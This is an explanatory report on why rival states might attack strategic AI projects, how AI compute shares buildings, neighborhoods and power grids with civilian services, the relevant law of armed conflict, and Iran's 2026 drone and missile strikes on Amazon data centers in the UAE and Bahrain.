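# Placing strategic AI projects among civilians as protection against attack

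## Why AI projects might be attacked, and what commingling means

Advanced AI systems run in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent these computers out to many customers at once. Suppose a state runs its most important AI project in a data center at the edge of a city. A bank and a hospital group rent machines in the same halls, apartment blocks stand across the road, and the building draws electricity from the same lines as the city. A rival state believes the project will soon give its owner military power that no other state could counter, so its leaders consider destroying the building with missiles.

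A *strategic AI project* is an AI development effort that a rival state sees as decisive for military or national power. Because this depends on what the rival believes, a commercial project can become strategic without its owners intending it. *Commingling* means placing strategic or military AI work in the same buildings, neighborhoods or power systems as civilian activity, whether or not the aim is protection. A strike on a commingled project would also harm people who have nothing to do with it, and the rival might hold back for that reason. The state that owns the project may have chosen the site with this in mind, or may have rented the nearest large data center.

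### Why a rival would want to attack

The best-known argument that states would attack each other's AI projects comes from a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and the threat would deter both from trying. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

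The argument depends on how fast a lead could grow. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a state whose AI systems could do AI research without human help a few months before anyone else's might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. It would end up with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. With such scientists and engineers to itself, it could field new weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including weapons that disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Promises of restraint would not help much. In the paper's example, American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. A rival that reasons this way has to act before the project succeeds. Sabotage under MAIM is therefore preemptive, and it works even if nobody learns who did it, whereas mutual assured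 destruction relies on the threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, restates the case as three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 percent likely). The second is that China therefore delays the American effort by at least six months (about 60 percent). The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent). Each probability assumes the earlier premises hold, so the chance of all three is roughly 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgment, and they cover every kind of sabotage, so the chance of a missile strike on a data center must be much smaller.

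Analysts disagree about whether an AI lead would be decisive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that even AI at human level across a wide range of tasks would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports Fearon's view but replies that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. AI capability can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, so two governments can look at the same project and reach very different conclusions about the balance of power. Whether a state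 attacks a data center depends on its own estimate, which may be wrong.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible attacks from least to most escalatory. Espionage comes first, with intelligence agencies finding out what a rival is building and where. Covert sabotage is next, followed by open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling systems or nearby power plants. Physical strikes on data centers rank above these, but the three call them "likely unnecessary". Quieter means may well be enough for now, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax.

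Delaney's list of attacks is longer and includes more severe ones. It includes hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections, the frequent assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid, tactical nuclear weapons, and finally nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of a continent. Delaney expects each level of escalation to be much less likely than the one before it.

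How much commingling matters depends on the type of attack. A spy who copies files doesn't hurt people nearby, and a pulse that burns out a continent's electronics hurts civilians wherever the AI project is. But if the attacker uses a conventional missile or bomb, the project's location largely determines who else gets hurt. Nearby civilians could therefore make an attacker hesitate to launch the kind of attack that states hold in reserve under the MAIM argument.

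That reserve could become more important as defenses improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which they call dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the biggest data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. So a state that secures its networks but leaves its buildings exposed pushes a determined rival toward missile strikes, the kind of attack that would most affect nearby civilians. This may not last, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to spread frontier training over many sites, without giant data centers.

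Critics doubt that a state would carry out such threats against a nuclear-armed rival, but planners have begun to discuss the idea seriously. In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes, who served in the Obama administration, urges American officials to rehearse when and how they would step in to keep China from building human-level AI. The report is a think tank's advice and does not commit any government to act. A French-language news story, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes Stokes calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, but notes that he still wants the government to plan for them.

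Armed forces have already attacked commercial data centers for other reasons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and in October Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Both attacks took place in wars already under way, so they show only that a state will hit a data center when it is at war with the country that hosts it. MAIM's claim that a state would start a conflict to stop an AI project is much stronger.

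### Three forms of commingling

In a *shared building or cloud*, strategic and civilian work run in the same data center, or on the same pool of rented machines spread across several data centers. The people at risk are mainly the other customers and those who depend on them, often far away, who could lose data and services. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that a 2021 fire at one data center in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million webpages offline.

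A *shared neighborhood* puts people who live and work around the building at risk of injury and death from blast, fire and debris, whether or not the computers inside do any civilian work. Reports from Bahrain in March 2026 suggest that a drone damaged an Amazon data center by hitting something nearby, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A weapon aimed at a data center can harm its neighbors at the same distance.

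With a *shared power grid*, an attacker can disable the AI project without touching the data center by cutting the electricity, but everyone else on that part of the network loses power too. If a missile destroys a substation that feeds both an AI project and a hospital, the hospital may have to run on generators for months, because damaged transformers can take that long to replace, as *From battlefields to data centres* in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out.

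A project can have any one of these forms of commingling without the others. A data center alone in a desert may hold a bank's accounts, while a defense ministry's computing hall in a suburb has neighbors but no outside customers. Moving a project to a remote place, as Delaney suggests for some cases, takes it away from its neighbors but may not change its ties to the public grid. The forms also hinder different kinds of attack. Apartment blocks across the road don't hinder a hacker, but a shared cloud may, because code that disables the provider's systems could also take down the bank.

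### Chosen and incidental commingling

Officials might commingle an AI project with civilians to discourage a strike on it. Commingling can also be a side effect of putting the project where computing power is available, affordable and quick to obtain.

Nearly all the public evidence points to the second explanation. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes commercial cloud companies as the only organizations currently able to manage computing at the scale that modern military operations need. Just Security reports that the Israeli military used Amazon's cloud for the company's "advanced capabilities in artificial intelligence", which gave it more than the government's own systems could. Companies also choose sites on commercial grounds. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that investors have put money into very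 large data centers in Saudi Arabia and Oman because energy there is cheap, and that security worries have not fully deterred them. UNIDIR also notes that operators plan for hackers and natural disasters but do not equip their buildings for military threats, so they are unlikely to have chosen sites with missiles in mind.

No government is known to have said publicly that it placed AI work among civilians as protection. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because the law forbids using civilians as shields and a government that did so would have strong reason to hide it. Suspicion is also weak evidence that a government has done so, and a rival preparing to strike would have a motive to make the accusation. Stronger evidence would be a planning document that lists nearby homes as an advantage, or a decision to reject a workable separate site explicitly because it had no civilians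 nearby.

The motive for a project's location can also change over time. A military might move its work to a commercial cloud for the computing power, discover some years later that its civilian co-tenants make an enemy hesitate to attack, and then refuse to move out for that reason. The civilians are in the same danger whatever the motive, so the definition of commingling leaves motive out.

### Two bodies of law

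International law has separate rules for when a state may use force and how it may use it, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *jus ad bellum and jus in bello*. The rules on going to war, *jus ad bellum*, come chiefly from the United Nations Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. The rules on fighting, *jus in bello*, are also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. They apply equally to both sides, regardless of who started the war or how good their cause is.

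Much of the debate over MAIM falls under the first body of law. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotaging it a form of self-defense. They are responding to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the attacker would still have to show that the particular data center was a lawful target and that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. The defender, too, would still have duties toward its own civilians, even if the attack was illegal.

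The law of armed conflict applies only once an armed conflict exists, and one begins when a state engages in hostilities with another. Just Security makes this point about Iran, whose bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain itself began an armed conflict with each of them. By the same reasoning, if a state fired a missile at a rival's AI project in peacetime, the strike would start an armed conflict, and the law would apply to that first missile.

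The main written rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers wars between states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that China joined in 1983 and that Russia is a party through the Soviet ratification of 1989. The United States and Iran signed in December 1977 but have never ratified, and Israel is not listed. According to the ILA American Branch (2020), the United States section of the International Law Association, the United States was worried in particular that the treaty might give some non-state groups the privileges of regular soldiers, and it decided in 1986 not to ratify.

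In a war between the United States and China, only one side would be a party to the treaty. Most of its targeting rules would still bind both sides as customary law, which consists of rules that states have come to follow as a legal obligation and that apply even to states that have not signed a treaty. Just Security analyzes the Gulf strikes on this basis and describes the treaty's definition of a lawful target as universally accepted. Some applications of that definition are still disputed. For example, the United States and Israel disagree with the Red Cross about how to treat the civilian part of a shared data center.

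## How strategic and civilian AI work come to share buildings and cities

The choices of whose machines run an AI project and where those machines are located largely determine whether a strike on the project would also damage a bank's records or a street of houses.

### From server to cloud region

A *server* is a computer built to run without a screen or a user at it. Technicians mount servers in a *rack*, a steel cabinet about as tall as a person. The racks stand in rows in a *hall* with its own power and cooling equipment, and a data center has one or more halls. AI chips need far more electricity than ordinary processors. The Modern War Institute says a rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a conventional rack. It also says many operators are refitting older data centers to hold both kinds, which brings AI chips into buildings that already do ordinary business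 computing.

Cloud companies group their data centers into zones and regions. In *Availability Zones*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) defines an *availability zone* as one or more data centers with independent power and network connections. AWS's *Global infrastructure* describes a *cloud region* as a place where the company has several such zones. Zones in the same region can be up to 60 miles apart, so that one flood or failed substation should not disable two of them, and data can still be copied between them in less than ten milliseconds. Microsoft has more than 200 data centers in 62 regions, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026).

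A customer picks a region, usually the nearest one, and ordinarily never learns which building holds its work. A defense ministry and a hospital that rent from the same region may therefore share a server, or their machines may be 60 miles apart. An attacker who knows only the region can't tell whose work a particular building holds. A hospital that keeps live copies of its records in two zones could lose one building and carry on, and so could a military target that does the same with its data.

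### Logical and physical separation

Cloud providers keep customers apart mainly with software. They divide one server into several *virtual machines*, each of which behaves like a complete computer, and rent these to different customers. Access controls and encryption stop one customer from reading another's data. This *logical separation* protects secrets well, but an explosion that destroys the server destroys every virtual machine on it. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) points out that military and civilian data separated this way still depend on the same physical equipment.

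*Physical separation* means different hardware. A military customer can have its own servers, locked room, building or region. Separate servers or a separate room give civilian customers little protection from a bomb, because fire, smoke and power failures spread through a building. Fire suppression can also cause water damage, which Amazon reported after Iranian drones hit its Gulf facilities in March 2026. A separate building protects other customers if it stands far enough away and has its own power supply, and a separate region protects them better.

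The Pentagon had hackers in mind when it wrote its rules on separating military work from other cloud customers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the American military's networks, sorts data into *impact levels*, from level 2 for the least sensitive to level 6 for classified information. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) permits logical separation between unclassified military work and other unclassified customers at levels 2, 4 and 5. The separation rules address the building only at level 6. To explain the rules, the agency cites flaws in virtualization software, cloud employees with privileged access, and police seizing storage that belongs to another tenant, but it does not mention missiles.

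The rules used to be stricter. Microsoft (2017) explained that level 5 data required dedicated equipment, physically separate from that of customers outside the federal government. DISA still describes its approach to level 5 as cautious, but it generally no longer requires separate hardware. Better isolation software may well justify that change as far as spying is concerned, but the change also means that American procurement rules allow more military work to run on machines that civilians use.

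DISA has a category for military equipment inside someone else's data center. The equipment counts as "virtually on-premises" if it is in a cage, a room or at least a set of locked cabinets, and if its network connections meet certain conditions. DISA then treats a few cabinets in a commercial building as if they were inside the fence of a military base. That makes sense for managing a network, but a pilot attacking the building would have to treat the cabinets and the rest of the hall as one target.

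### Which military clouds are shared

The Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, is worth up to $9 billion. It went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 and covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data, as Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported for the Associated Press. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies can now bid for their part of a larger successor, while a second contract will cover everything else.

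The four companies separate military work in different ways. The table below combines reporting by The Intercept, an American news site, with documentation from Microsoft and Oracle.

| Service | Who shares the hardware | Location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's US DoD regions | Defense Department only | Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia |
| Microsoft's US Gov regions | Federal, state and local agencies and their partners | Arizona, Texas and Virginia |
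| Oracle's US DoD regions | Defense Department only | Ashburn (Virginia), Chicago and Phoenix |
| Amazon's Pentagon regions | Defense Department only | Undisclosed |
| Google's services for the Pentagon | Public cloud for some work, isolated networks for the rest | Undisclosed |

Exclusive regions have no outside customers, but they still have neighbors. Chicago and Phoenix are among the largest cities in the United States, and Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. An exclusive region may not even have its own building. When Microsoft announced its two exclusive regions, FedScoop's *Microsoft slates new cloud centers dedicated to Defense Department* described separate data centers near the company's existing government sites, while Data Center Dynamics reported that the regions would go inside an existing government data center. Microsoft calls the regions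 physically separated, which fits either account.

A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government* also recommends that military customers put new work in the shared US Gov regions instead of the exclusive DoD regions, and consider moving existing work there too. It does so because the shared regions had 150 services approved for level 5 data, while the exclusive ones had 60. The other tenants in the shared regions include state and local governments, tribal bodies and agencies that handle criminal-justice records. No private bank or shop rents space in these buildings, but a strike on one could still interrupt public services unconnected to the military.

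The best-documented military regions hold the less sensitive work. The Intercept mentions Microsoft's exclusive regions while discussing classified data, but Microsoft says that they accept only unclassified information and that secret data goes to a different service. According to The Intercept, Google says that even some top-secret work can run in data centers it manages, and an outsider can't tell which of them hold it.

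Less is publicly known outside the United States. The Intercept reports that Project Nimbus, an Israeli government contract with Amazon and Google, supplies cloud services to civilian agencies, the defense ministry and state-owned weapons companies. Sharing a contract doesn't prove that these customers share machines, and neither company has shown publicly where the military work runs. Google executives worried internally that they could not tell how the Israeli military was using the company's services. Israel's military has also used Microsoft's Azure cloud. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the defense ministry while reviewing reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance.

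### Frontier models and their training sites

The strategic projects in the argument for sabotage are frontier AI developers, whose hardware matters at least as much as the Pentagon's rented clouds. Several of these developers now sell to governments, and *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) lists steps they took toward this. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Anthropic joined with Amazon and the software company Palantir to sell its AI model, Claude, to defense customers. Google removed its pledge against weapons work in February 2025, and in August Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the American government.

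The Intercept reports that Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon collapsed in a dispute over safety guardrails, although the company's chief executive still wanted to work with the military. American forces had reportedly used Claude to speed up airstrikes on Iran.

Amazon's $11 billion data center in Indiana supplied half a million chips that helped build Claude. Anthropic also arranged to use Colossus 2, a SpaceX site on the edge of Memphis, from June 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers. Anthropic's work therefore runs in buildings that belong to at least two other companies, which have their own uses for the space. Little has been disclosed about what else runs in the same halls, so a rival that wanted to stop the next model would have little public information about which civilian services it would also disrupt.

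### Why governments rent shared machines

Militaries buy commercial computing mainly because it is better and arrives sooner. Buzatu argues that leading companies can provide more advanced computing, in larger amounts, than governments could build as quickly. When the Pentagon announced its 2022 contract, its chief information officer, John Sherman, praised the contract's "really cutting-edge cloud capabilities". The US Navy gave more bureaucratic reasons for its own orders under the contract. DVIDS, the American military's news service, reported that a single purchasing office would speed up buying and bring cloud costs together.

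Frontier AI systems are so large that it is hard to imagine a government building a separate one for itself. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Colossus 2 data center at $58 billion, more than six times the value of the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract, for computing power equal to about 1.8 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Advanced chips are also scarce, and a few companies have already bought a large share of them. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* estimates that six American firms account for 70 to 75 percent of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities that cloud and internet companies run. A government that refused to rent from such firms would have to wait for chips and then, possibly for years, for a grid connection.

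Sharing also lowers the cost of capacity that would otherwise sit idle. If a military needs 10,000 chips during a crisis and 1,000 in a normal week, a cloud company can rent the other 9,000 to other customers the rest of the time. Redundancy is cheaper too, because a customer that rents in three availability zones gets three sets of buildings and power supplies without constructing any of them. Separating military from civilian work would lose part of these savings. Hickey and colleagues, who advise technology companies at the law firm Mayer Brown, say that many firms may not be able to separate the two at present, particularly when a government buys the same product as everyone else.

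South Korea keeps its armed forces' computing separate in a Defense Integrated Data Center, and Buzatu recommends that other states move in the same direction. The center shows that a state can run a dedicated cloud for defense work, but not that it could do the same for frontier training, where a single site costs tens of billions of dollars.

Buzatu goes further, arguing that the mixture of military and civilian use can't plausibly be called incidental or temporary because militaries keep choosing shared systems for their quality. The point about permanence is persuasive. A government that renews a shared contract year after year knows that civilians use the same buildings, but that doesn't mean it wants them there.

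### Why serving needs users nearby and training does not

AI companies use their chips mainly to train models and to serve them. *Training* produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers over weeks or months. *Serving*, or inference, runs the finished model to answer people's requests. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that serving is sensitive to delay, so companies have a reason to place it near users, while training depends much less on location.

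Light travels through optical fiber at about 125 miles per millisecond, so a request to a data center 1,000 miles away spends about 16 milliseconds on the round trip, before any delay in network equipment. That can matter for a live voice conversation or a fraud check on a card payment, but it hardly matters for a chatbot that needs ten seconds to write an answer. Training can happen a long way from any city because no user is waiting for a response. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into one site, but that site doesn't need to be near users. The finished model is a set of files that the developer can copy to wherever the users are.

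Training and serving overlap in practice, since a company can train a model on a cluster in spring and serve customers from it in summer. Brookings cites a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that serving will use more energy than training from 2027, but also a 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear, because higher demand could lead developers to invest more in training as well. If serving does overtake training, city sites would become somewhat more important, but less than the simple rule suggests. Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, a trade-press article, reports that available power now matters more than delay when companies choose a site.

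### Where new American data centers are going

*Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Seets and Radde (2026), reports that 67 percent of planned American data centers are in rural areas. Seets and Radde took more than 1,500 planned data centers from an industry database in February 2026 and sorted them by the Census Bureau's definitions of urban and rural. Of the more than 3,000 data centers already operating, 87 percent were urban. The 67 percent figure is often repeated, including by the Modern War Institute, which gives it without a source in a discussion of AI sites.

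The figure is accurate as a count of planned facilities, but it doesn't measure AI capacity. A small storage site and a large training campus each count once, and the total includes land that companies have set aside but not built on.

The Daily Yonder's *Mapping rural data center development finds growing opposition* reached a very different result with data from June 2026. Only about 12 percent of projects that were under construction or recently approved were rural. Several differences explain the gap:

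- The Daily Yonder counts a place as rural only if its whole county lies outside a metropolitan area. The Census definition also includes thinly populated land on the edge of a metropolitan county.
- Pew includes early plans. The Daily Yonder's 12 percent leaves out more than 113 proposals in rural counties that had not reached approval.
- The databases differ in size. The Daily Yonder's source listed 529 operating data centers, and the news site calls its data preliminary.

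The Daily Yonder's definition is more useful than the Census Bureau's for judging who would be near an explosion, because a field that the Bureau calls rural may border a suburb. Small towns also get very large projects. A $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle is under construction in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which has about 13,000 people.

Epoch AI's database covers 99 large AI sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Texas has 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Many of the new sites cluster near power lines and fiber in the Midwest and South. That fits a move away from the coasts, though the state counts don't show how close the sites are to homes.

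Some proposed campuses would be remote. The Modern War Institute describes a 7.2-gigawatt project on 13,000 acres in Montana and a 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah with its own gas-fired power station. A square of 40,000 acres is about eight miles on each side, so a building in the middle could be four miles from the nearest neighbor. If built, such projects could move a good deal of AI capacity away from homes within a few years.

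### How many people live near the largest sites

Many people live near data centers, but the broad counts include data centers of every kind. Seets and Radde found that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating one. Planned sites would add only 4 percent, which fits with their more rural locations. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper in which a team led by University of Cambridge researchers estimated that up to 343 million people worldwide live within about 6.2 miles of one of more than 6,000 data centers. The team was studying heat, and the distance reflects how far away they could detect warming.

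Five or six miles is far beyond the blast of a conventional warhead. A one-mile radius is closer to the area a missile might endanger if it missed or set off a large fire. *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center* (Jacobson, 2026) counts schools within that distance, but again for all data centers. Nobody appears to have published the number of residents within a mile of each of the largest AI sites.

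The best measurements for a single site come from air pollution research on Colossus 2. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two satellites to track nitrogen dioxide from the turbines that power it, which are in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the Tennessee line. About 116,000 people live in the area where pollution rose by more than a set threshold. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, and 30,000 are children. The increase in pollution halved within about 2.4 miles of the turbines. Scientific American reports that a local coalition counted at least ten schools and three daycare centers within two miles of the power plant.

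The figures show that one of the most valuable AI sites in the world has a power plant beside densely populated neighborhoods. They do not estimate how many people a strike would hurt, because the researchers drew their boundary around the pollution, which drifts with the wind. The first turbines arrived in August 2025 and the fleet was still growing in July 2026, so the shift toward open country is far from complete.

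### China's western data centers

Under China's national Eastern Data, Western Computing program, which the government launched in 2022, companies build data centers in western and inland provinces to handle work from the crowded east. Four of the program's eight computing hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have plentiful energy, and are meant for work that tolerates delay, such as storage, backups and much AI training. The other four are around Beijing, Shanghai, the Guangdong coast, and Chengdu and Chongqing, where they can respond quickly to nearby users. The government has presented the program as a way to use western energy and develop poorer regions, not as a defense against attack.

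Even China's western hubs have cities. Huawei has one of the country's largest AI data centers in Horinger, a county in Inner Mongolia. Hohhot, the regional capital, administers the county and has more than three million people. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report that uses the site to examine China's shortfall in computing power. If China spreads a large project over many sites instead of one campus, an attacker would have to hit more sites to stop it and consider different neighbors at each one.

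## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026

According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon opened a cloud region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022. Banks, delivery apps and payment companies in the Gulf came to depend on them. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, and some hit Amazon's data centers or landed nearby. According to Opinio Juris, this is believed to be the first direct military attack on a major American cloud company.

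### The first strikes, March 1 and 2

Published accounts date the strikes anywhere from March 1 to March 3. Amazon's notices, which IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces, largely explain the discrepancy. They use Pacific time, 12 hours behind the UAE, so an event on the morning of March 2 in the Gulf appears under March 1. Amazon's first mention of drones reached most readers on March 3.

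The first UAE zone failed at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon's early explanation that "objects" had struck the data center, "creating sparks and fire". Firefighters shut off the building's power, including its generators, while they put out the fire. Just Security identifies the weapons as Shahed 136s, Iranian drones that explode on impact.

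The next morning, a second UAE zone and one of the Bahrain zones lost power within about an hour of each other. Amazon called both failures localized power issues. Its notices about the Bahrain failure appear in IsDown's *Increased Connectivity Issues and API Error Rates* (2026). The Stack calculates that Amazon said drones were the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble.

In that statement Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that one had hit "in close proximity" to a third in Bahrain. But some reports, including Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, count three direct hits. Amazon was in the best position to know, and it had no obvious reason to admit two direct hits and hide a third. Just Security could not tell whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something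 else.

### Why the backups failed

The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut their power, and water used to suppress fires caused more damage in some places. On March 2 Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day, because crews had to fix cooling and power systems and check that the sites were safe. By early the next morning it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery.

Amazon's main file-storage service keeps data in several zones and can survive the complete loss of one. It worked normally after the first UAE zone went offline on March 1. When the second failed, only one of the region's three zones was left, and customers' attempts to store or retrieve files began failing at high rates. Machines already in use in the surviving zone kept running, but for a time nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. Amazon's database service also failed, as did other products that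 rely on it and on file storage. By the evening of March 3, customers could save and retrieve new files, but full access to older ones depended on repairs to the damaged buildings.

The distance between zones protects against local accidents, but an attacker with many drones can hit two zones, and even 60 miles is a short flight for a long-range drone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that customers' standard recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once, and that customers are responsible for their own backups farther away.

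Amazon's March notices mention the safety of its staff several times but report no deaths or injuries at the sites.

### Civilian services and the move to other regions

People in the UAE lost access to many apps, including some for banking and food delivery. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, named five companies with outages or degraded service: Careem (rides and deliveries), Talabat (food delivery), Sarwa (trading), and the financial companies Alaan and Hubpay. All five were running again by the time it published the list, shortly after Amazon's statement about drones. EnterpriseAM's own website also went down. Its staff moved the site to another Amazon region and restored missing data by hand from copies on their own computers.

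Customers recovered much faster than Amazon could repair the buildings. A company with a recent copy of its data in another country could restart there within days, but one whose only copies were in the damaged zones had to wait for Amazon. The UAE region was still disrupted on March 11, when Just Security noted that nobody knew the full extent of the damage to civilian services.

Amazon's advice became more urgent as the damage became clear. On March 2 it told customers in Bahrain to use the other zones there, which were still working. By March 3 it was strongly recommending that all customers with computing work in the Middle East move it to the United States, Europe or Asia. It also reminded them to consider network delay and data residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a particular country. A bank bound by such rules might have needed a regulator's permission to use its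 backups abroad, even if they were working.

### Bahrain goes offline

A customer who followed only the first piece of advice and moved to another zone in Bahrain may have had to move again three weeks later. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log kept by a networking company that rents from Amazon, records trouble in a second Bahrain zone from March 23, while the first was still out of service. That night Amazon confirmed that drone activity had disrupted the region, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates the loss of the second zone to April, but Alkira's log and Amazon's statement make March 23 the better date.

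Amazon said in its statement on Bahrain that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. But *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from the database company MongoDB, warned at one stage that customers could not move their Bahrain databases elsewhere or restore them from backups, and that there was no way to recover data stored only in Bahrain. On April 2, the software company Kong told its customers to expect an "indefinite outage" in the region.

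Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said the same day that it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's Bahrain center. A statement from Bahrain's Interior Ministry partly supports the claim. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the ministry said crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company, and that Amazon declined to discuss any specific strike. Amazon has not confirmed a direct hit in Bahrain, and the near miss in March is still the only strike there that it has described in any detail.

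An internal Amazon memo from around this time rated some zones in both regions as "hard down" and others as impaired but functioning. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* quotes the memo, in which Amazon told staff it had no timeline for a return to normal. On April 30 the company said publicly that neither region could support customers' applications and that repairs would take several months. The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* reports that Amazon also stopped billing for both regions.

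The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed after an alleged Iranian attack on three ships on July 7. On July 21 the Revolutionary Guard said that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, which it had already claimed to have destroyed in April. When *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported the claim, neither Amazon nor the Bahraini and American governments had responded. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Tom's Hardware) found no apparent effect on Amazon's services. The region was already offline and Amazon had long since moved its customers elsewhere, so there could be no new outage to confirm the strike.

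### Permanent losses

On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data or resources held only in Bahrain, or only in the UAE zone that had caught fire on March 1. Markovic reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across more zones than the system was designed to lose. Amazon did not say how much of that damage came from the March strikes and how much from later attacks.

Work continued on the other two UAE zones. One of them had stayed in operation in March, but Amazon listed it among the affected zones, without explaining what went wrong, in a notice reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. The company said most customers had set up again in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. It did not say how many had permanently lost data or what kind of data they had lost.

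Amazon said it was replacing the damaged UAE equipment and would report on progress in the coming months. It promised the next update on Bahrain for early 2027, and by then customers there will have gone at least ten months without normal service.

### Tehran and the threats to other companies

American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5 in response to the strikes on Amazon, according to Opinio Juris. According to the post, it was unclear which of the city's 15 data centers had been damaged or destroyed. The evidence is much weaker than for the strikes in the Gulf, because no operator published a running log of failed zones and the post does not identify who used the buildings or which services stopped. If the account is right, both sides attacked data centers within the first week of the war.

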